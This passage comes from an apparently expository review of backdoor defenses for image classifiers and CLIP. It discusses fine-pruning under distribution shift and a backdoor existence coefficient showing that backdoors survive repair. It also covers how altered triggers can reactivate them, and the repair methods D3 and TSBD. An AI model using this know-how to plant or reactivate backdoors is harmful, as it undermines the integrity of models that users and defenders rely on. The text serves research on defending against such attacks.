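Against the Blended attack, plain fine-tuning worked poorly with images the network had already seen and better with unseen ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that the unseen images pushed the weights further from their backdoored starting point. But where previously seen images already removed the backdoor, unseen ones made attack success more variable and sometimes raised it. A defender who can't measure attack success can't tell which case applies, but can see the loss of accuracy if they also have suitable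 test images.

Without such images, shifted data would also lead the defender to prune useful neurons. Suppose a traffic-sign network learned from photographs taken by day and by night, but the defender has only daytime ones. Neurons that recognize signs in the glare of headlights would look dormant, and she would prune them early. Her measured accuracy would not change, so her stopping rule would not trigger, and fine-tuning on daytime images would not train the network to recognize signs at night again.

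As a remedy, Wei and colleagues propose applying a learned transformation to the clean images before the repair. The backdoored network guides this transformation, which makes the images more like those the network was trained on. They report substantial improvements across the different kinds of data. However, the repair then depends on signals from a network that the attacker trained, which is a risk if the attacker anticipates the method.

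### Backdoors that return after repair

A low attack success rate shows that the original trigger no longer works on the repaired network. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, asked whether the backdoor had gone as well. They first identified the neurons in each layer that responded most to the trigger. They then compared how these neurons reacted to triggered images in three networks: the backdoored one, the repaired one and one that never had a backdoor. If S is a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical reactions, the score for one layer is

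[S(repaired, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)] / [1 − S(clean, backdoored)]

and the average over all layers is the backdoor existence coefficient. It is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. If the clean network has a similarity of 0.40 and the repaired network 0.85, for instance, the layer scores 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, so the repaired network still reacts to the trigger much more like the backdoored network than like the clean one.

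For the three attacks and three defenses that Zhu and colleagues plot together, attack success fell almost to zero while the coefficient remained high. They then showed that a slightly altered trigger could reactivate the backdoor. This worked for attackers who could see the repaired network's weights, for those who could only query it, and for those who could do neither and had to practise on other repaired networks. The experiments covered nine attacks and eight defenses, on image classifiers and on CLIP, a model that links images to text.

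Eggen and colleagues found that an optimized trigger can fool a network that never had a backdoor, so an altered trigger that works doesn't by itself prove that the old backdoor survived. The coefficient is stronger evidence because it compares internal reactions to the original trigger. Calculating it requires that trigger, the backdoored network and a clean network for comparison, so a researcher can use it but a defender can't.

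As Min and colleagues found in 2024, a repaired network can also relapse, and *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* describes this recovery as rapid.

Both studies draw conclusions about post-training defenses as a group. Fine-pruning's mechanism suggests that it would usually leave some of the backdoor in place. The defender prunes one layer, so the earlier layers that detect the trigger lose no neurons and can change only through fine-tuning. If four layers each scored 0.9 and a repair reduced the last score to 0, the coefficient would still be 0.675. An attacker could then search for an altered trigger that reaches the target class by another route, from the intact detectors through channels that pruning had to keep.

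A channel that the defender has physically removed cannot come back, whatever the attacker does to the trigger and however long the network trains afterwards, but fine-tuned weights can drift back towards their old values. A backdoor that depends entirely on dormant neurons in the pruned layer should therefore stay removed, while one that fine-tuning had to overwrite is more likely to return.

### How far better fine-tuning helps

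A better second stage could fix many of these failures. The image-dependent attack looked impossible to mitigate from its pruning curves. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* reports that D3, the 2024 defense that moves weights far from their starting point, reduced this attack's success rate to 0.05% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions.

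Other methods keep the two-stage plan but treat suspect neurons differently. The same paper describes TSBD, which identifies backdoor-related weights from how they change when the network unlearns clean data, instead of ranking neurons by dormancy. It resets those weights and then fine-tunes the network on clean data.

More clean data mainly improves accuracy and doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will be removed, since ordinary fine-tuning failed in most of the D3 experiments even when it used all the available clean samples.

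The amount of fine-tuning matters too. The tests of CatBack and the latent-direction attack used only five epochs, compared with 100 in BackdoorBench. Epochs are a poor unit for comparison, because five epochs on a large clean set can involve more training steps than 100 on a small one. Still, when the people proposing an attack fix the amount of fine-tuning, their results may understate what a defender could achieve by fine-tuning for longer.

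Eggen and colleagues write that fine-tuning "trivially succeeds given sufficient epochs", since it then amounts to retraining. This is only partly right, because continued training is equivalent to training from scratch only if it moves the weights so far from the attacker's that the starting point no longer matters.

Retraining was impractical for the 2018 user, but it is more practical for someone adapting a pretrained model. Eggen and colleagues started with weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and their networks needed only five epochs on each new data set, the same number they later allowed the defender. A user adapting such a model could discard the suspect network and repeat the adaptation herself if she has enough clean data and trusts the pretrained weights.
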